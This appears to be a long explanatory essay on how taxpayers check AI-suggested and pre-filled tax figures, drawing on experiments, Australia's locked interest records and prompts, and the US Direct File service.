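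For a simple figure, a cropped image of the receipt might therefore help Karin more than a sentence about why the software chose €84. She can check the figure against the image, while a fluent explanation may only repeat the mistake. The study suggests that the whole document may be better for complicated questions, presumably because a short passage can leave out relevant details.

### What carries over to a taxpayer

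The ranking of errors by how often people catch them probably carries over from the emissions tables to tax filing, but the detection rates are much less likely to. A wrong digit should be easier to catch than an outdated rule, because a taxpayer can see the right digit on her document but may never have learned the right rule.

Karin has an advantage over Beck and colleagues' participants because she knows the facts behind her return, such as that she cycles to her customers and that the ukulele was for her niece. The participants had no comparable knowledge of the companies in the tables. Karin resembles an expert doing her own work, but only for facts about her life. She may know no more about allowances and depreciation than the participants knew about electricity accounting.

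Beck and colleagues' participants, like those in the tax experiments, had the evidence in front of them. If having to type one number discouraged corrections, having to find a payslip could well discourage more. The effect of effort therefore seems likely to carry over to tax filing, where it may be larger.

The comparison is harder because taxpayers can profit from a wrong suggestion, whereas the participants could not, so their mistakes reflect oversight, trust or difficulty. If the software read an €84 receipt as €840, Karin might knowingly leave the error, but she has a reason to add a receipt that it missed. The failure of the bonus in the emissions experiment does not mean that money has no effect, but its effect should depend on who benefits from the error.

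Participants finished the ten tables in about nine minutes, and the quality of the first three suggestions had no lasting effect. Karin, however, files once a year and forms her impression of the software over several years. Three returns without a noticeable mistake might persuade her to stop checking in the fourth, and a short experiment could not detect this.

Errors are also likely to be rarer in real returns than in the experiment, where more than half of the scored suggestions were wrong and participants were often reminded that checking was worthwhile. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, describe a "prevalence effect", in which people miss more of the things they are looking for when those things are rare. They studied medical images, but if the effect also applies to tax returns, a taxpayer who sees one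 wrong figure in fifty would catch a smaller share of errors than someone who sees four in seven.

### What people say about using AI to file

According to CBS News, a poll by the software company Adobe found that about 26% of people were using AI to file their 2025 returns, up from 11% a year earlier. These figures are self-reported, and nobody compared them with people's actual returns.

The wording could also cover very different activities. CBS News describes them as "using AI to file", but does not give the question Adobe asked or the number of people who answered. One respondent may have asked a chatbot what a deduction means, while another may have copied a figure from one into her return. Caroline Bruckner, the tax professor in the same article, points out that tax preparation software already includes AI, so some people who answered "no" may have approved suggested values without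 knowing it.

Neither percentage measures how many people checked what the AI told them. A rise from 11% to 26% could mean that more taxpayers are accepting wrong figures, or only that more are asking for explanations in plain English.

### What an acceptance rate hides

A software company has much better data than a pollster, because it can count how many suggestions its users leave unchanged. But this acceptance rate says little about whether they check. The share of final figures that are wrong depends on three quantities:

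- e, the share of suggestions that are wrong
- d, the share of wrong suggestions that users correct
- o, the share of right suggestions that users spoil by changing them

If users always replace a wrong suggestion with the right figure when they change it, then

final error rate = e(1 − d) + (1 − e)o

The first part counts undercorrections and the second counts overcorrections. Suppose 4% of suggestions are wrong, users correct 60% of those, and they spoil 0.5% of the right ones. Out of 10,000 suggestions, 400 are wrong. Users correct 240 and leave 160. They also spoil 48 of the 9,600 right suggestions. That makes 208 wrong figures, or 2.08%.

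Users corrected 240 wrong suggestions and replaced 48 right ones with wrong values, so they accepted 97.1% of suggestions. If they had corrected none of the wrong suggestions but still replaced the 48 right ones, they would have accepted 99.5%. The acceptance rate would have risen by only 2.4 percentage points, although the final error rate would have more than doubled.

| Wrong suggestions (e) | Share of these corrected (d) | Suggestions accepted | Final figures wrong |
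|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 60% | 97.1% | 2.1% |
| 4% | 31% | 98.3% | 3.2% |
| 4% | 0% | 99.5% | 4.5% |
| 8% | 30% | 97.1% | 6.1% |

All four rows are based on the assumption that users change 0.5% of correct suggestions to wrong figures. The second row uses the detection rate for rule errors from Beck and colleagues. The first and last rows have the same acceptance rate, 97.1%, but the last has almost three times as many wrong figures, so a company that knew only its acceptance rate could not tell which of the two situations it was in.

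By the same formula, users reduce the number of errors only if they correct more figures than they spoil, that is, if ed > (1 − e)o. When 4% of suggestions are wrong and users spoil 0.5% of the right ones, they have to correct more than 12% of the wrong ones. If the software improves until only 1% of suggestions are wrong, and users still spoil right ones at the same rate, they have to correct more than 49.5%. If only 0.5% are wrong, they have to correct more than 99.5%, so human review could hardly reduce the number of errors.

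Even then, review may be worthwhile if users spoil figures by a few euros and catch mistakes of several thousand.

When only 4% of suggestions are wrong, there are 24 right suggestions for every wrong one. If the share of right suggestions that users change to wrong figures falls by one percentage point, that prevents as many errors as a 24-point fall in the share of wrong suggestions they correct would cause. The small effort added by the typing requirement could therefore reduce the total number of errors if it mainly stopped careless changes. But if users already make very few of these changes, there are few errors left to prevent.

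### Several steps behind one correction

A single figure for d also hides the reasons why users leave errors in place. Suppose Karin looks at 70% of wrong suggestions, notices the error in 90% of those, and corrects 95% of the errors she notices. Then

d = 0.70 × 0.90 × 0.95 ≈ 0.60

If she rarely looks, a better image of the receipt will not help much.

*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation of payment reviews in an American food assistance programme, also separates detection from correction. It assumes that AI flags 80% of the errors it could detect and that human reviewers correct 80% of the real errors it flags, so 64% of detectable errors are corrected. If either rate falls to 60%, the share corrected drops to 48%, and 17 jurisdictions reach their target through AI-flagged review alone, whichever rate falls. The researchers assumed these rates rather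 than measuring them, so the simulation cannot predict how taxpayers would behave. But it illustrates why better detection can make up for people failing to act on flagged errors only up to a point.

The time users spend on a figure is at best a weak sign that they have compared it with anything, so companies should be wary of using it to measure checking. In Beck and colleagues' study, participants spent an average of 54 seconds on wrong suggestions and 55 on right ones, and those who judged a suggestion correctly took no longer on average than those who did not. The slowest participants were more accurate after statistical adjustment, but they also rejected more right suggestions.

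### Planting errors in simulated returns

A researcher can measure d directly by planting a wrong suggestion and seeing whether people correct it. Fonseca and Grimshaw tested reported values this way, and a company could do the same with figures that its software appears to have read or predicted.

Researchers also use planted errors to test automatic checkers. In *To Err Is Human* (2025), they used an AI system to look for mistakes in published research papers. People reviewed 316 of the mistakes it reported and confirmed 263, or 83%. This review didn't measure how many mistakes the system had missed, so the researchers inserted 90 of their own, and it found 60% of them. Similarly, a tax company can examine every change its users make and still not know which wrong figures they accepted.

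A realistic test would use few errors. One wrong figure in a return with 20 suggestions gives an error rate of 5%, close to the 4% in the example. Some participants should receive returns with no errors, so that nobody can assume there is one to find. The errors should include wrong digits, categories and predicted amounts, as well as outdated rules, and only some of them should favour the taxpayer.

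If 400 people each received one planted error and 60% corrected it, the margin of error on that 60% would be about plus or minus five percentage points. The same people would see 7,600 correct suggestions in total. At an overcorrection rate (o) of 0.5%, they would change about 38 of these to wrong values, which is enough for a rough estimate of o.

Such a test still has the weaknesses of the earlier tax experiments. For example, participants working from an invented taxpayer's receipts can't check the figures against their memory of their own purchases. A company could instead plant errors in its customers' actual returns, but it would have to remove every one before filing. If its software missed one, the test could cause a customer to file a false return.

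### Matching real returns with later reports

Another way to measure checking is to wait until better information arrives. Suppose Karin photographs her wage statement and the software reads the figure. Her employer separately reports her wages to the tax authority. If researchers can combine the original suggestion, the filed figure and the employer's report, they can identify what happened:

| Suggested | Filed | Later reported | Result |
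|---|---|---|---|
| €38,000 | €38,000 | €38,000 | Right suggestion accepted |
| €33,000 | €38,000 | €38,000 | Wrong suggestion corrected |
| €33,000 | €33,000 | €38,000 | Undercorrection |
| €38,000 | €36,500 | €38,000 | Overcorrection |

The software company has the first figure, the original suggestion, and the tax authority has the third, so they would need to share data. Without the suggestion, the authority could still count wrong wage figures, but it couldn't tell whether the software or the taxpayer had introduced them.

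Matching measures what people do with their own money, which a simulated return can't reproduce. But it works only for amounts that someone else also reports. It could test whether people check wages read from a standard form, but not whether they check the cost of tuning tools or the category of a ukulele. The later report can also be wrong, as the duplicate slips in Canada showed, so researchers would need to investigate a sample of the mismatches before counting them as taxpayers' errors.

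The two methods are most informative together. Suppose a company's tests show that its software misreads 4% of wage figures, and people in a simulation with planted errors correct 60% of wrong figures and spoil 0.5% of right ones. The formula then predicts that 2.08% of filed wage figures will be wrong. If matching shows that 3.5% are wrong instead, and the software's error rate and the rate of spoiled figures are the same outside the simulation, real users are correcting only about 25% of the software's errors.

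## Choosing which figures to fill in and how users can change them

How many wrong figures users miss depends partly on how the software presents them. When a figure is available for a field, the designer can leave the field blank, show the figure beside it, fill it in, fill it in and ask the user to confirm it, or fill it in and lock it.

### Five ways to present a figure

If a field is blank, Karin has to find the amount herself. She may mistype it, or enter nothing because she doesn't know she can claim anything, like the Danish donors who missed out on tax relief before pre-filling. Blank fields suit facts that only the taxpayer knows and software could only guess, such as how much of her phone bill was for business.

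When the program shows a suggestion beside an empty field, the figure enters the return only if Karin puts it there. If she ignores the suggestion, the field stays empty instead of containing a wrong figure. The suggestion can still influence her, as the AI's estimates influenced the pathologists. Showing suggestions this way suits predicted amounts that she can't check against any document, such as the €600 for car costs. It also suits last year's figures for things that change, such as her commute.

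Filling in the field saves users the most effort, but it also makes them more likely to leave errors uncorrected, since a user who does nothing accepts the figure. This approach suits amounts that are rarely wrong and easy to check, such as wages an employer reported or a total the software read from a standard form.

The designer can also fill in the field and require users to tick a box confirming the figure. Some users will then check it, but others will tick the box without looking, especially if every field has one. In van Dijk and colleagues' experiment, confirmation helped only when the figures were too high. It probably works best when used for a few costly items and phrased as a question about a fact instead of a number. "Do you still live 14 kilometres from work?" would remind Karin of her move, while "Is 14 correct?" might not.

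A lock prevents careless or dishonest changes to correct figures, but it also makes wrong figures harder to correct. In the British experiment, more people left a wrong figure in place when changing it took two extra ticks. Locks suit figures that are almost never wrong and that users often change without good reason, but not figures that software has inferred and only the taxpayer can check.

### When to fill in a figure

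Whether to fill in a field at all depends on the expected cost of each choice. Suppose that

- p is the probability that the software's figure is wrong
- q is the probability that the user's own entry would be wrong
- L is the loss from an undetected error
- s is the value of the time that filling in the field saves
- m is the share of wrong figures that users miss

With a blank field, the expected loss is qL. With a filled field, it is pmL, because only the errors that users miss cause a loss, and the user saves time worth s. Filling in the field is therefore better if

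pmL − s < qL

Adding s to both sides and dividing by mL gives the limit for p:

p < (qL + s) / (mL)

Here is an example with invented numbers. If users get 3% of their own entries wrong, an undetected error costs $200, filling in the field saves $1 worth of time and users miss half of the wrong figures, the limit is

(0.03 × 200 + 1) / (0.5 × 200) = 7 / 100 = 7%

The software can be wrong more than twice as often as the user and still be worth using, mainly because users catch half of its errors. The less they check, the lower the limit:

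| Share of wrong figures that users miss (m) | Highest acceptable probability of error (p) |
|---|---|
| 25% | 14% |
| 50% | 7% |
| 75% | 4.7% |
| 100% | 3.5% |

Different kinds of error need different limits. In the emissions experiment, participants missed 18% of wrong digits but 69% of figures that broke the counting rules. If taxpayers did the same, and the other numbers above stayed the same, the limit would be about 19% for figures the software might have misread and 5% for figures that depend on a rule. Users may also be less willing to correct an error that lowers their tax. If they left 90% of inflated deductions uncorrected, the limit for a deduction would be 3.9%.

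The limit also depends on the amount at stake. It rises to 26% for an error that costs $10, because a dollar's worth of saved time is valuable relative to that amount. For an error that costs $5,000, the limit is 6.0%, and the time saved hardly matters.

The formula doesn't account for users changing correct figures to wrong ones. If they do this to 0.5% of correct figures, the 7% limit falls to about 6.1%. The formula also treats m, the share of errors users miss, as fixed, although people may miss a larger share when errors are rare. A designer who measures m in a test with many planted mistakes could therefore underestimate it and set the limit too high.

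The probability p has to be specific to each figure, because an average doesn't show which figures to leave out. Zucker and Given (2026) make this point about the simulation by Goodman and colleagues in *The Future of Tax Filing*, an insiders' account of the American service Direct File. A government that pre-filled everyone's return might be right about 40% of the time, but it wouldn't know which 40%. When software reads a figure from a document, a calibrated confidence score estimates the chance that this particular figure is correct, so a 7% limit would mean filling in only figures with scores above 0.93.

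The same reasoning applies to the other displays. Suppose 5% of the figures are wrong, and a request for confirmation lowers the share of these errors that users miss from 50% to 40%. If each missed error costs $200, the request saves 0.05 × 0.10 × $200 = $1 per figure on average, so it is worthwhile if it takes less than a dollar's worth of the user's time. If 0.5% of the figures are wrong, the request saves only ten cents per figure.

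If users cannot change the filled-in figures at all, they can't correct wrong figures or introduce new errors. Locking the figures therefore reduces errors only if users would introduce more than they correct. If 0.2% of the figures are wrong and users would correct half of those, locking helps when they would make more than about 0.1% of the right figures wrong, whether by accident or on purpose. In practice, tax authorities need to leave some way of correcting mistakes, so the effect also depends on how many people use that option.

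### Australia's locked interest records

The Australian Taxation Office (ATO) introduced such a lock for bank interest in July 2022. Accountants had been concerned about taxpayers changing pre-filled amounts. In Accountants Daily's *180k July returns needed fixing, says ATO*, Tony Greco of the accountants' body IPA called it "a worry" when people manually adjusted or removed them.

The figures are values reported by banks. *myTax 2022 Interest* (2022) explains how the lock works in myTax, the online filing service of the Australian Taxation Office (ATO). If the ATO considers a record reliable, the taxpayer sees an alert saying the ATO "has confidence in this data" and can't delete the record. To change the amount, she selects "Adjust" and reads a warning that an incorrect change may lead to penalties or a tax bill. She then selects "Adjust" again, gives a reason and enters the new amount.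 She can freely edit or delete records that don't have the alert.

Professional tax agents see the same distinction as a "Y" or "N" beside each amount, according to Thomson Reuters' *Enhanced Prefill* (2023). To change an amount marked "Y", they choose a reason code, such as "C" for a child's account.

The ATO's *Enhanced Pre-fill*, a one-page summary of the results, gives several figures for the first season, each with a different base:

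| What the ATO counted | Out of | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Interest records it locked | 20.2 million records | 13.35 million (66%) |
| Taxpayers with a locked record | 11.75 million taxpayers | 8.6 million (73%) |
| Taxpayers who adjusted their interest and gave a reason | 3.74 million returns with interest | 0.24%, or about 9,000 |
| myTax users who continued past the first warning | 2.2 million who started a return between July and October 2022 | 1.31%, or about 29,000 |
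| Tax agents who raised the interest to at least the pre-filled amount | Agents who saw an error message because their figure was lower | 92.3% |
| Cases that the ATO's own model would have adjusted | The same four months of 2021 | Down 74% |

The most common reason for an adjustment was that the account belonged to a child. The agents' error message appeared 50,642 times for 28,108 taxpayers, which means many agents must have seen it more than once for the same client.

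Users of myTax saw three deterrent messages before they could make an adjustment, and some gave up at each one. The 1.31% and the 0.24% describe different groups, so comparing them gives only a rough indication, but it suggests that more than four in five users who passed the first message gave up before changing anything.

The ATO judged the lock a success and extended it. Since July 2024, taxpayers have also had to give a reason before changing government pensions and allowances or interest from joint accounts (ATO, *Pre-filling your online tax return*, 2026). They don't have to send documents with the change, but the ATO may contact them for more information (ATO, *High certainty pre-fill data expanding to cover more fields*, 2024).

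### Accurate data or discouraged users

The low number of adjustments could mean that the data were accurate or that the warnings discouraged people from correcting them. About 0.24% of returns would show an adjustment if 0.24% contained a wrong record and everyone affected fixed it, or if 1% contained one and only a quarter of those affected fixed it.

Accurate data cannot easily explain the 74% drop, though, because the banks' records are unlikely to have improved that much in a year. The lock probably did stop people from making changes. The ATO had no comparison group, so something else may have contributed, but such a large fall right after the lock came in is unlikely to be chance.

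It is harder to know whether those people would have been right to change the figure. The ATO's model presumably compares the interest on the return with the bank's record. If so, a taxpayer who gives up hiding her interest would drop out of its count and appear as a success, and so would a parent who gives up removing her child's interest, even though removing it would have been correct.

The tax agents' response is a little more informative. They don't pay the client's tax and have professional reasons to get the return right, yet 92.3% of them raised the figure. Many had probably overlooked an account. But accepting the ATO's amount is also the quickest way to clear an error message, so some agents may have accepted it even though it was wrong.

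Some records are certainly wrong for the person who sees them. The ATO's *Recurring data issues* lists interest from children's accounts as a known problem for every year from 2009 to 2026. Joint accounts also cause errors. In an example on the ATO's pre-filling page, a return shows $24 of interest although the taxpayer received only $12, possibly because the bank recorded a joint account in one name. The original lock covered accounts with a single holder. A joint account recorded in one name would look like one of those, so the bank's mistake could have led the ATO to lock the incorrect record.

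The warning may also deter people from correcting errors that favour them. If the bank had reported too little, an honest taxpayer who wanted to raise the figure would go through the same steps and read the same warning about penalties.

Most of the changes the lock prevented would probably have been wrong. A bank knows how much interest it paid, and people can lower their tax by declaring less. But the lock probably led some parents and joint account holders to pay tax on other people's interest. To estimate how many, the ATO could ask a random sample of users who turned back at a warning what they had wanted to change.

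None of this supports locking a suggested value. The ATO locked copies of amounts that banks had paid, and even these were sometimes assigned to the wrong person. A model's estimate of Karin's car costs is not based on a record of what she paid.

### Sources and review in Direct File

In the United States, taxpayers could change the wage figures in Direct File, a free filing service that the IRS ran in 2024 and 2025. In its second year, the service could import wage statements (Forms W-2) and, from April, statements of bank interest. Taxpayers saw which forms the IRS held, chose which, if any, to import, added any missing information and reviewed each imported form before moving on.

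According to the IRS (2025), 98% of taxpayers who could import a wage statement did so, as did 94% of those who could import a statement of interest income. They later changed 3.3% of the imported wage statements. Some corrected an amount or the employer's details, while others only added back the cents missing from the IRS's data.

That rate is about 14 times Australia's 0.24%, but the difference doesn't measure the effect of the Australian lock. The American figure counts forms instead of taxpayers, includes trivial edits, and covers a document with many more fields than an interest record. Neither rate shows how many wrong figures users left unchanged.

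The designers required the service to always explain where imported data came from. A note beside a wage statement told the taxpayer that her employer files the form with the government every year, and that she should ask the employer for a corrected copy if anything was wrong.

The IRS also wanted these explanations to increase trust in the data. But a taxpayer who learns that a figure comes from official records may see less reason to compare it with her payslips. For a suggested value such as Karin's €84, a cropped image of the receipt would avoid this problem, because it shows the source and lets her check the figure.

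The designers preferred to call the feature "import" and generally avoided "pre-fill", so that people wouldn't think the service was completing the whole return. Zucker and Given doubt that the distinction accomplished much. They think it matters more that people have to choose to import the data, because a taxpayer who has requested it is more likely to understand that she remains responsible for it.

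The service locked the Social Security number, which the taxpayer had already verified when she signed in, and offered a link explaining why she couldn't change it. It skipped the questions about a security PIN if the IRS had not issued her one. This worked because the IRS creates these PINs and so knows who has one. Rejections related to the PIN fell by 78%.

Skipping questions about interest would have been a mistake, because the IRS often receives interest statements late. They arrive on 13 April on average, two days before the usual filing deadline, and the IRS has only 80% of them by 22 May. A taxpayer with no statement on file in March may well have earned interest. Zucker and Given suggest using earlier returns to ask about it. The software could show her that she usually reports $200 to $300 of interest, ask whether she had any this year, and explain that the forms may not have arrived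 yet. This prompt reminds her of the income without putting last year's amount in the return.

Direct File did something similar for health insurance. Towards the end of the 2025 season, it checked whether the IRS held a certain insurance form for the taxpayer and told her if it did, but she still had to enter the details herself. Returns rejected for lack of the related tax form fell by 28.3%. According to the IRS, the reminder also took far less work to build than importing the whole form, so a designer can start with reminders and fill in the figures later.

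Imported wage data was incomplete because the IRS receives wage statements through the Social Security Administration, which drops or combines some of the boxes, including those needed for state taxes. Most users still had to find their own copy of the form, which Zucker and Given say badly limited the import's usefulness. But this may have had an accidental benefit, since users with the original in hand could easily compare it with the screen.

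Married couples faced a greater risk of omitting income because the service could import forms only for the spouse who had signed in. One user reported forgetting the other spouse's wage statement and filing without it, having received no alert. The imported figures may all have been correct, but a section that already contains some income can look complete.

Direct File also retrieved each form only once, when the taxpayer started her return. If her employer corrected the form later, she had to enter the change herself. TIGTA's *Direct File Activity for the 2025 Filing Season* (2026) lists corrected forms among the data the service could later have imported.

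A correction made in an editable field may not last. Zucker and Given warn that if a taxpayer changes the figure for tax withheld from her wages, the IRS will almost certainly notice the difference and restore the employer's figure. Changing the wage figure could trigger a review. They recommend that an edit start a check of the employer's form, so that the correction reaches the source of the mistake.

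### What became of Direct File

The IRS never had the chance to build this. The Treasury Department's *Report on the Replacement of Direct File* (2025) announced in October that the IRS would suspend the service because of its high cost and low use. That year, the IRS accepted 296,531 returns filed through Direct File, out of about 146 million nationwide, and each Direct File return cost at least $138. The service was not available for the 2026 filing season, and the IRS had set no future launch date, according to an agency email quoted in Mint's *IRS kills Direct File Option for 2026*.

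The IRS now offers the import in another form, which lets taxpayers bring their wage statements, interest statements and several other items into certain commercial tax programs. They still choose what to import and have to enter a spouse's information by hand.

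## Catching errors before the return is submitted

Before a taxpayer submits a return, the software can still display a prompt, a message suggesting that she check an entry. Unlike the lock on Australian interest records, a prompt doesn't make an entry harder to change. She can correct the figure, leave it alone, or replace a correct figure with a wrong one.

Many checks need only a fixed rule. CPA Australia (2026), an accountants' body, lists several that the ATO has proposed for trust returns, including one that compares the losses a trust deducts with the losses it carried forward on its previous return. A fixed rule cannot determine how much a piano tuner should have spent on her car, so software must predict that figure before it can flag the one she enters.

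### From a prediction to a prompt

*Predictive model based identification of potential errors in electronic tax return* (Goldman, Laaser and Mascaro, 2019), a patent that Intuit applied for in 2014, describes the procedure. Suppose Karin types €2,400 for car costs. The software feeds some of her other entries, such as her occupation and revenue, into a model, which outputs a range, say €300 to €900. Because her entry falls outside this range, the software prepares what the patent calls a "non-binding suggestion". A separate part of the program then determines whether Karin sees an alert.

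The software can repeat the check as the user fills in the return. If Karin later enters 8,000 kilometres of business driving, the model may raise its range to €2,000 to €2,800, and the software then withdraws the alert. New information can also lead it to flag an entry that passed the first time. An alert may also point to an empty field, such as the one for Karin's piano income. The patent doesn't show how many errors such alerts catch, or whether TurboTax works this way.

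An unusual entry is not necessarily worth a prompt. Australia's myTax therefore has separate models for likelihood and consequence, according to the Australian Public Service Commission's *Nudge messaging using real-time analytics at tax time*. The simplest way to combine the two is to multiply them. Suppose one entry has an 80% chance of being wrong, with €20 of tax at stake, and another has a 10% chance, with €1,500 at stake. The expected errors are

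0.80 × €20 = €16 and 0.10 × €1,500 = €150

If users correct 30% of errors after a prompt, a prompt is worth €4.80 for the first entry and €45 for the second. A designer who puts the cost of an interruption at €5 would show only the second prompt, even though the first entry is far more likely to be wrong.

Which errors tax software flags depends partly on whether the tax authority counts taxpayers' losses as well as its own. If it counts only lost revenue, the software will never prompt a taxpayer about a deduction she has forgotten to claim.

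### Prompts in myTax

The ATO's models run when the taxpayer ticks the declaration box to lodge her return. They use nearest-neighbour analysis and neural networks to compare her claims with those of people with similar attributes, such as income and occupation. For some prompts, the ATO instead compares an entry with data it has matched from other sources, or with her earlier returns, as it explains in a statement on its use of AI (ATO, 2025). If an amount differs too much from the expected one, a message prompts her to check it, and she decides whether to change anything.

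Running the models at the end lets them use the whole return, but users then see the prompt when they thought they had finished, and some may no longer have their receipts at hand.

With these prompts, a model checks amounts that people have entered, which is mostly the reverse of the emissions experiment, where people checked figures they believed came from AI. Errors in work-related expenses, which taxpayers largely report themselves, account for the largest share of the tax Australia loses from individuals who are not in business.

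In 2020, nearly 340,000 taxpayers, about 7.5% of myTax users, received a prompt, and the ATO estimates that their adjustments had a revenue impact of around A$37 million. For the 2023–24 income year, the Australian Public Service Commission reports over 712,000 prompts and an estimated A$92.6 million of revenue protected. That is about A$109 per prompted taxpayer in 2020 and A$130 per prompt in 2023–24, though the averages are not quite comparable because one person can receive several prompts.

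The ATO also ran a randomised trial, which is much better evidence than a count of adjustments because some people would have changed their returns anyway. In 2023–24, taxpayers who saw a message were 2.5 times more likely to review their return than those who didn't, and 3 times more likely to adjust it.

Without the underlying rates, these ratios could describe a small effect or a very large one. The table shows three possibilities, assuming that "3 times more likely" means three times as likely and that the A$92.6 million comes only from adjustments the prompts caused.

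| Would adjust without a prompt | Adjust with a prompt | Extra adjustments from 712,000 prompts | Revenue per extra adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 6% | about 28,000 | A$3,250 |
| 10% | 30% | about 142,000 | A$650 |
| 20% | 60% | about 285,000 | A$325 |

The first row looks unlikely. At a 30% tax rate, an average of A$3,250 in tax would mean that people cut their deductions by more than A$10,000 each time. The real rates are probably closer to those in the lower rows, unless a few very large corrections account for much of the money.

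The prompts seem to have worked mainly by getting more people to review the return, and only slightly by making reviewers more likely to change something. If everyone who adjusted a return also counted as having reviewed it, dividing the two ratios shows that the share of reviewers who made a change was 3 / 2.5 = 1.2 times as high with a prompt as without one.

However, some adjustments make a correct return wrong. Suppose a nurse correctly claims A$1,800 for courses, sees a message that her claim is unusual, and cuts it to A$900 because she doesn't want trouble. The treasury gains revenue, but her return is now wrong. To separate such cases from real corrections, the ATO would have to audit a random sample of adjusted returns, along with some that people left unchanged after a prompt.

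Australia's national audit office, the ANAO, found a related weakness in a 2025 audit of the ATO's use of AI. It saw no evidence of structured, regular monitoring of the models the ATO had built and deployed. It did find some monitoring and evaluation of the models for work-related expenses, which may include those behind the prompts, but the ATO's regular reports included no baselines for measuring the models' effect. The ATO accepted all seven recommendations and plans to have a common approach to monitoring its models by December 2026.

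Prompts can also fail without anyone noticing at first. According to the ATO's *Tax Time 2024 update* (2024), in the first days of July 2024 the pre-filling report showed its indicator for low-confidence data but not the message asking users to check that data. Users who have learned to expect a warning may take its absence to mean the data are fine.

The ATO is slowly extending the method. CPA Australia says the ATO's work for 2026 includes prompts for taxpayers other than individuals. The Australian Public Service Commission says the ATO is cautious about adding more prompts because each new one may weaken the effect of the others.

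### Lowering a claim until the warning disappears

A prompt that depends on the amount claimed also lets users work out the limit. In 2017 Chartered Accountants Australia and New Zealand, a professional body, warned a parliamentary inquiry that some people might be exploiting this. According to iTnews' *Are users 'gaming' myTax to get bigger deductions?*, the body's members suspected that less scrupulous users lowered a deduction step by step until the prompt no longer appeared, then filed the highest amount that passed.

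The accountants suspected this but had no data on how often it happened. They also had a commercial interest, since tax agents compete with myTax for clients. At the time, 74% of Australian taxpayers still used an agent. But the tactic is easy to imagine. If Karin has no car costs, she might enter €1,200 and see a warning, try €1,000 and see it again, and then enter €900 without a warning.

The usual measure of success would overstate the prompt's effect in such cases. Karin would count as a taxpayer whom the prompt had helped, because she reviewed her return and reduced her claim by €300, although €900 of false costs remain. The prompt did reduce the damage, but she also learned from it how much she can claim next year without seeing a warning, and she can tell other people.

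The ATO could look for probing in its own records if it keeps the successive amounts that people enter. Someone correcting a typing error would usually change €6,000 to €600 in one step, while someone searching for the limit would make several small reductions and stop just below the amount that triggers the prompt. Many claims just below that amount would make the accountants' suspicion much more plausible, although some could come from honest people who cut a genuine claim to avoid attention.

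### Prompts about right and wrong entries

An experiment at the University of Exeter tested whether prompts lead to correct entries. In *An experimental investigation of the use of nudges embedded in tax filing*, Fonseca, Grimshaw and Kotsogiannis (2018) asked 555 UK residents to categorise 16 expenses for the fictional owner of a company that fits solar panels, and to enter the amounts. Most came from pools of people who had described themselves as self-employed or as entrepreneurs. Participants could earn up to £10 and lost some of it for every mistake. Nobody could gain by cheating, so the experiment measures only honest mistakes.

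After submitting the form, each participant saw a feedback report and could change entries or confirm the return. The clearest comparison is between two of the seven groups. One group of 80 people saw a report without prompts, while the other, of 76 people, saw up to four prompts about the categories where their totals were furthest from the correct ones.

| | No prompts | Prompts about the participant's own errors |
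|---|---|---|
| Went back and resubmitted | 7.5% | 77.6% |
| Changed at least one value | 3.8% | 61.8% |
| Average gain in correct values | 0.05 | 1.07 |

People clearly noticed the prompts and acted on them. The gain in accuracy was more modest. Two-thirds of the second group received four prompts, yet the average participant ended up with only about one more correct value. Among people who had first put a given expense in the wrong category, the share who then moved it to the right one ranged from 17% to 35%:

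| Expense | Moved to the right category, no prompts | Moved to the right category, with prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Kitchen fitted at the workplace | 0% | 35% |
| Purchase of a second van | 0% | 28% |
| Donation to charity | 0% | 26% |
| Fuel for Michael's own car | 0% | 18% |
| Speeding fine | 3% | 17% |
| Tools for fitting solar panels | 0% | 17% |
| Repair of the first van | 0% | 17% |

Knowledge of the rules made a large difference for some of these errors. After prompts, 40% of participants who had read guidance before their first attempt corrected the charity donation, compared with 11% of those who hadn't. Those who had read it presumably knew where to look again. Each prompt linked to the guidance on its category, but few participants clicked the link.

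The wording of the prompts also mattered. The prompt about "other business expenses" listed fines and charity donations as common mistakes, and people who saw it were significantly more likely to correct the donation. When a message flagged a problem without showing what would be right, participants made many changes but not significantly more corrections.

Some changes made the return worse. Michael could claim part of the fuel for his own car, and most people had chosen the right category for it. After the prompts, 12.3% of them changed it to a wrong one, usually by dropping the claim. The published percentages are consistent with eight of 65 people changing a correct category to a wrong one and two of 11 correcting a wrong one, so the prompts did more harm than good for this expense. Fonseca and colleagues think some people took the message to mean they should remove the claim, when they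 only needed to adjust the amount.

Participants also made a kind of mistake that hadn't existed before the prompts. Some moved an expense to another category and added it to the new total but forgot to subtract it from the old one, so it was counted twice. Software that calculates the totals itself would prevent this.

Other groups always received the same prompt, whatever they had entered, so many people got a false alarm, meaning a prompt about a correct entry. In one group of 80, everyone got the warning about "other business expenses", though 35 had not misused that category. Those 35 introduced significantly more errors than similar people who saw no prompt. In another group, 47 of 78 received an unnecessary warning about the cost of goods, with no detectable effect. After a third prompt, about the tax allowance for equipment, a few people replaced correct entries with wrong ones, but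 too few to rule out chance. False alarms can therefore introduce errors into a correct return, although the groups were too small to show how often.

The researchers knew the correct totals, which gave the prompts in the 76-person group an advantage that no real system has. But participants had no records of their own to consult, so Karin might do better than they did if asked about tuning tools she remembers buying.

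The researchers' software showed prompts only once, after the first submission. This would prevent users from testing one amount after another, which the Australian accountants feared they would do. It would also miss any mistakes users made while responding to the prompts. A second check limited to the fields they had just changed might be a reasonable compromise.

### A general reminder in California

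A message that is the same for everyone cannot show which figure is correct. *2018 Tax Filing Season Honesty and Accuracy Nudge* (Kennedy, Linos and colleagues, 2020) describes a 2018 test of one such message on real returns, which researchers ran with California's tax authority and a commercial software provider. Of 11,557 filers, a randomly chosen group saw a reminder just after typing their address. They read that they were responsible for completing the return honestly and accurately, and were asked to tick a box, though they could continue without doing so.

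The reminder had no detectable effect on the income people reported or the tax they owed. After limiting the influence of very high incomes, the researchers could rule out an increase of $15 or more in the average tax bill. Contrary to the researchers' expectations, people who saw the reminder claimed more of one kind of deduction than people who did not see it.

One exception was errors in the amount of tax already withheld from wages, which fell by 0.38 percentage points, or 44%. But only about 85 people in the whole sample (0.74%) had such errors on their returns, and the researchers examined more than 28 outcomes, so one or two would probably look significant by chance. Kennedy and colleagues call the result suggestive.

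Part of the problem may have been that hardly anyone paid attention to the reminder. Fewer than one person in 200 clicked the link that explained it. It also appeared before people had entered any amounts, so it gave them nothing specific to check. In the Exeter experiment, only 7.5% of participants went back when the feedback report named no category. In Fonseca and Grimshaw's earlier experiment, a message worked better when it appeared after a low entry than when it was always displayed. These results favour prompts about particular figures, provided the software picks the right figures often enough.

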